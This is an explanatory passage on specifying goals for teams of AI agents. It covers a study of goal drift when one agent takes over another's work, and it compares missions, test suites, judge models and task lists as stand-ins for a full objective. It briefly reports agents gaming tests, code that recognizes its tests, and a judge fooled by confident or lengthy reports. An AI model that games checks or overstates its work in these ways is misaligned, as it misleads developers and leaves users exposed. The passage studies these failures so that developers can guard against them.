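If each handover loses 3%, five lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. The 3% is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that an agent corrects an earlier misunderstanding. Agents can correct misunderstandings more easily if each receives the original request along with its own subtask. The book also recommends that no agent pass on more authority than it received. This limits the harm from a misunderstanding but doesn't correct it.

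*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) tested what happens when one agent takes over another's unfinished work. The agents managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximize profit, while news and messages pushed them to favour companies with low emissions. GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, but the newer models in the test kept to it almost perfectly for 30 steps when they did the work from the start.

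The results were different when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the profit goal over the next ten steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning turned on, usually identified the right goal but had difficulty returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini returned to the goal consistently only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Without that sentence, an agent could reasonably invest new money for profit and leave the old stocks alone.

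This experiment is closer to a coding agent claiming a half-finished task than to delegation, in which one agent writes a new instruction for another. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may recover better. But the result is a good reason for developers to test how an agent responds to a teammate's misguided work.

It may be hard to agree on what counts as drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no standard criterion for distinguishing drift from acceptable adaptation. A team might change its priorities because of new intelligence, which may be what its commander wants, or because it misread the order. An observer who sees only the change can't tell which has happened.

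### Missions, tests, judges and task lists

Since developers can seldom write a complete objective, they use substitutes. Each handles the missing limit on password attempts differently.

| Substitute | What it can leave unspecified | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Written mission | What "secure" and "finished" mean | The person who asked for the feature, on checking it |
| Test suite | Anything without a test | A user, or an attacker |
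| Judge model | Anything the judge can't see or its criteria omit | Whoever runs the software |
| Task list approved by a person | How good each part must be, and how the parts fit together | The approver, if the gap shows in the list |

A written mission is the easiest goal to produce and lets agents use their judgement, but it gives the team no number to improve and no definite point at which to stop. If the mission's only mention of security is the word "secure", the developer may not find out how the agents interpreted it until she tries repeatedly to guess a password herself.

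A test suite is much more precise, and it comes closest to the team objective in the robotics formulas. A developer can estimate an agent's difference reward by removing its changes and counting how many tests still pass. But this count weights every test equally unless the developer sets different weights. With equal weights, an agent that fixes ten spelling mistakes would earn a higher reward than an agent that stops strangers from logging in.

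Tests also leave out whatever their author didn't think of. Carlini's tests, for example, let through a compiler that produced inefficient code. A faulty test can encourage cheating, as Vaid's did. Users are likely to notice slow code, but they may not notice that a program recognizes its tests until it fails on something else.

A judge model can assess qualities that are hard to test, such as whether a plan is complete. The developer still has to choose the criteria, and the judge has to interpret them, so part of the problem of specifying the goal remains. Judges may also give longer answers higher scores, as Dochkina acknowledged. If the judge reads only the agents' report, a confident statement that the login page is secure may be enough to get a high score. Judge scores are also a poor basis for difference rewards in large teams, because removing one agent's work may change the score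 by less than it varies when the judge rates the same work again.

A task list is the only one of the four that shows a person how the agents have interpreted the goal before they start work. Someone who knows about security can see that the list has no task for limiting password attempts and add one, but someone without that knowledge will probably approve the list as it is. The list also doesn't specify how many attempts to allow, or whether the limit should work with the password-reset page that another agent is writing.

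Developers can combine these methods. For the login feature, the developer could approve the task list, require a test for each task, and hide some of the tests so that the agents can't write code just to pass them. She would also have to decide what happens when an agent discovers a new task. If she has to approve every addition, the agents may spend much of their time waiting for her. If she lets them add small tasks freely, she needs a rule for what counts as small, and the agents will have to interpret the rule too.
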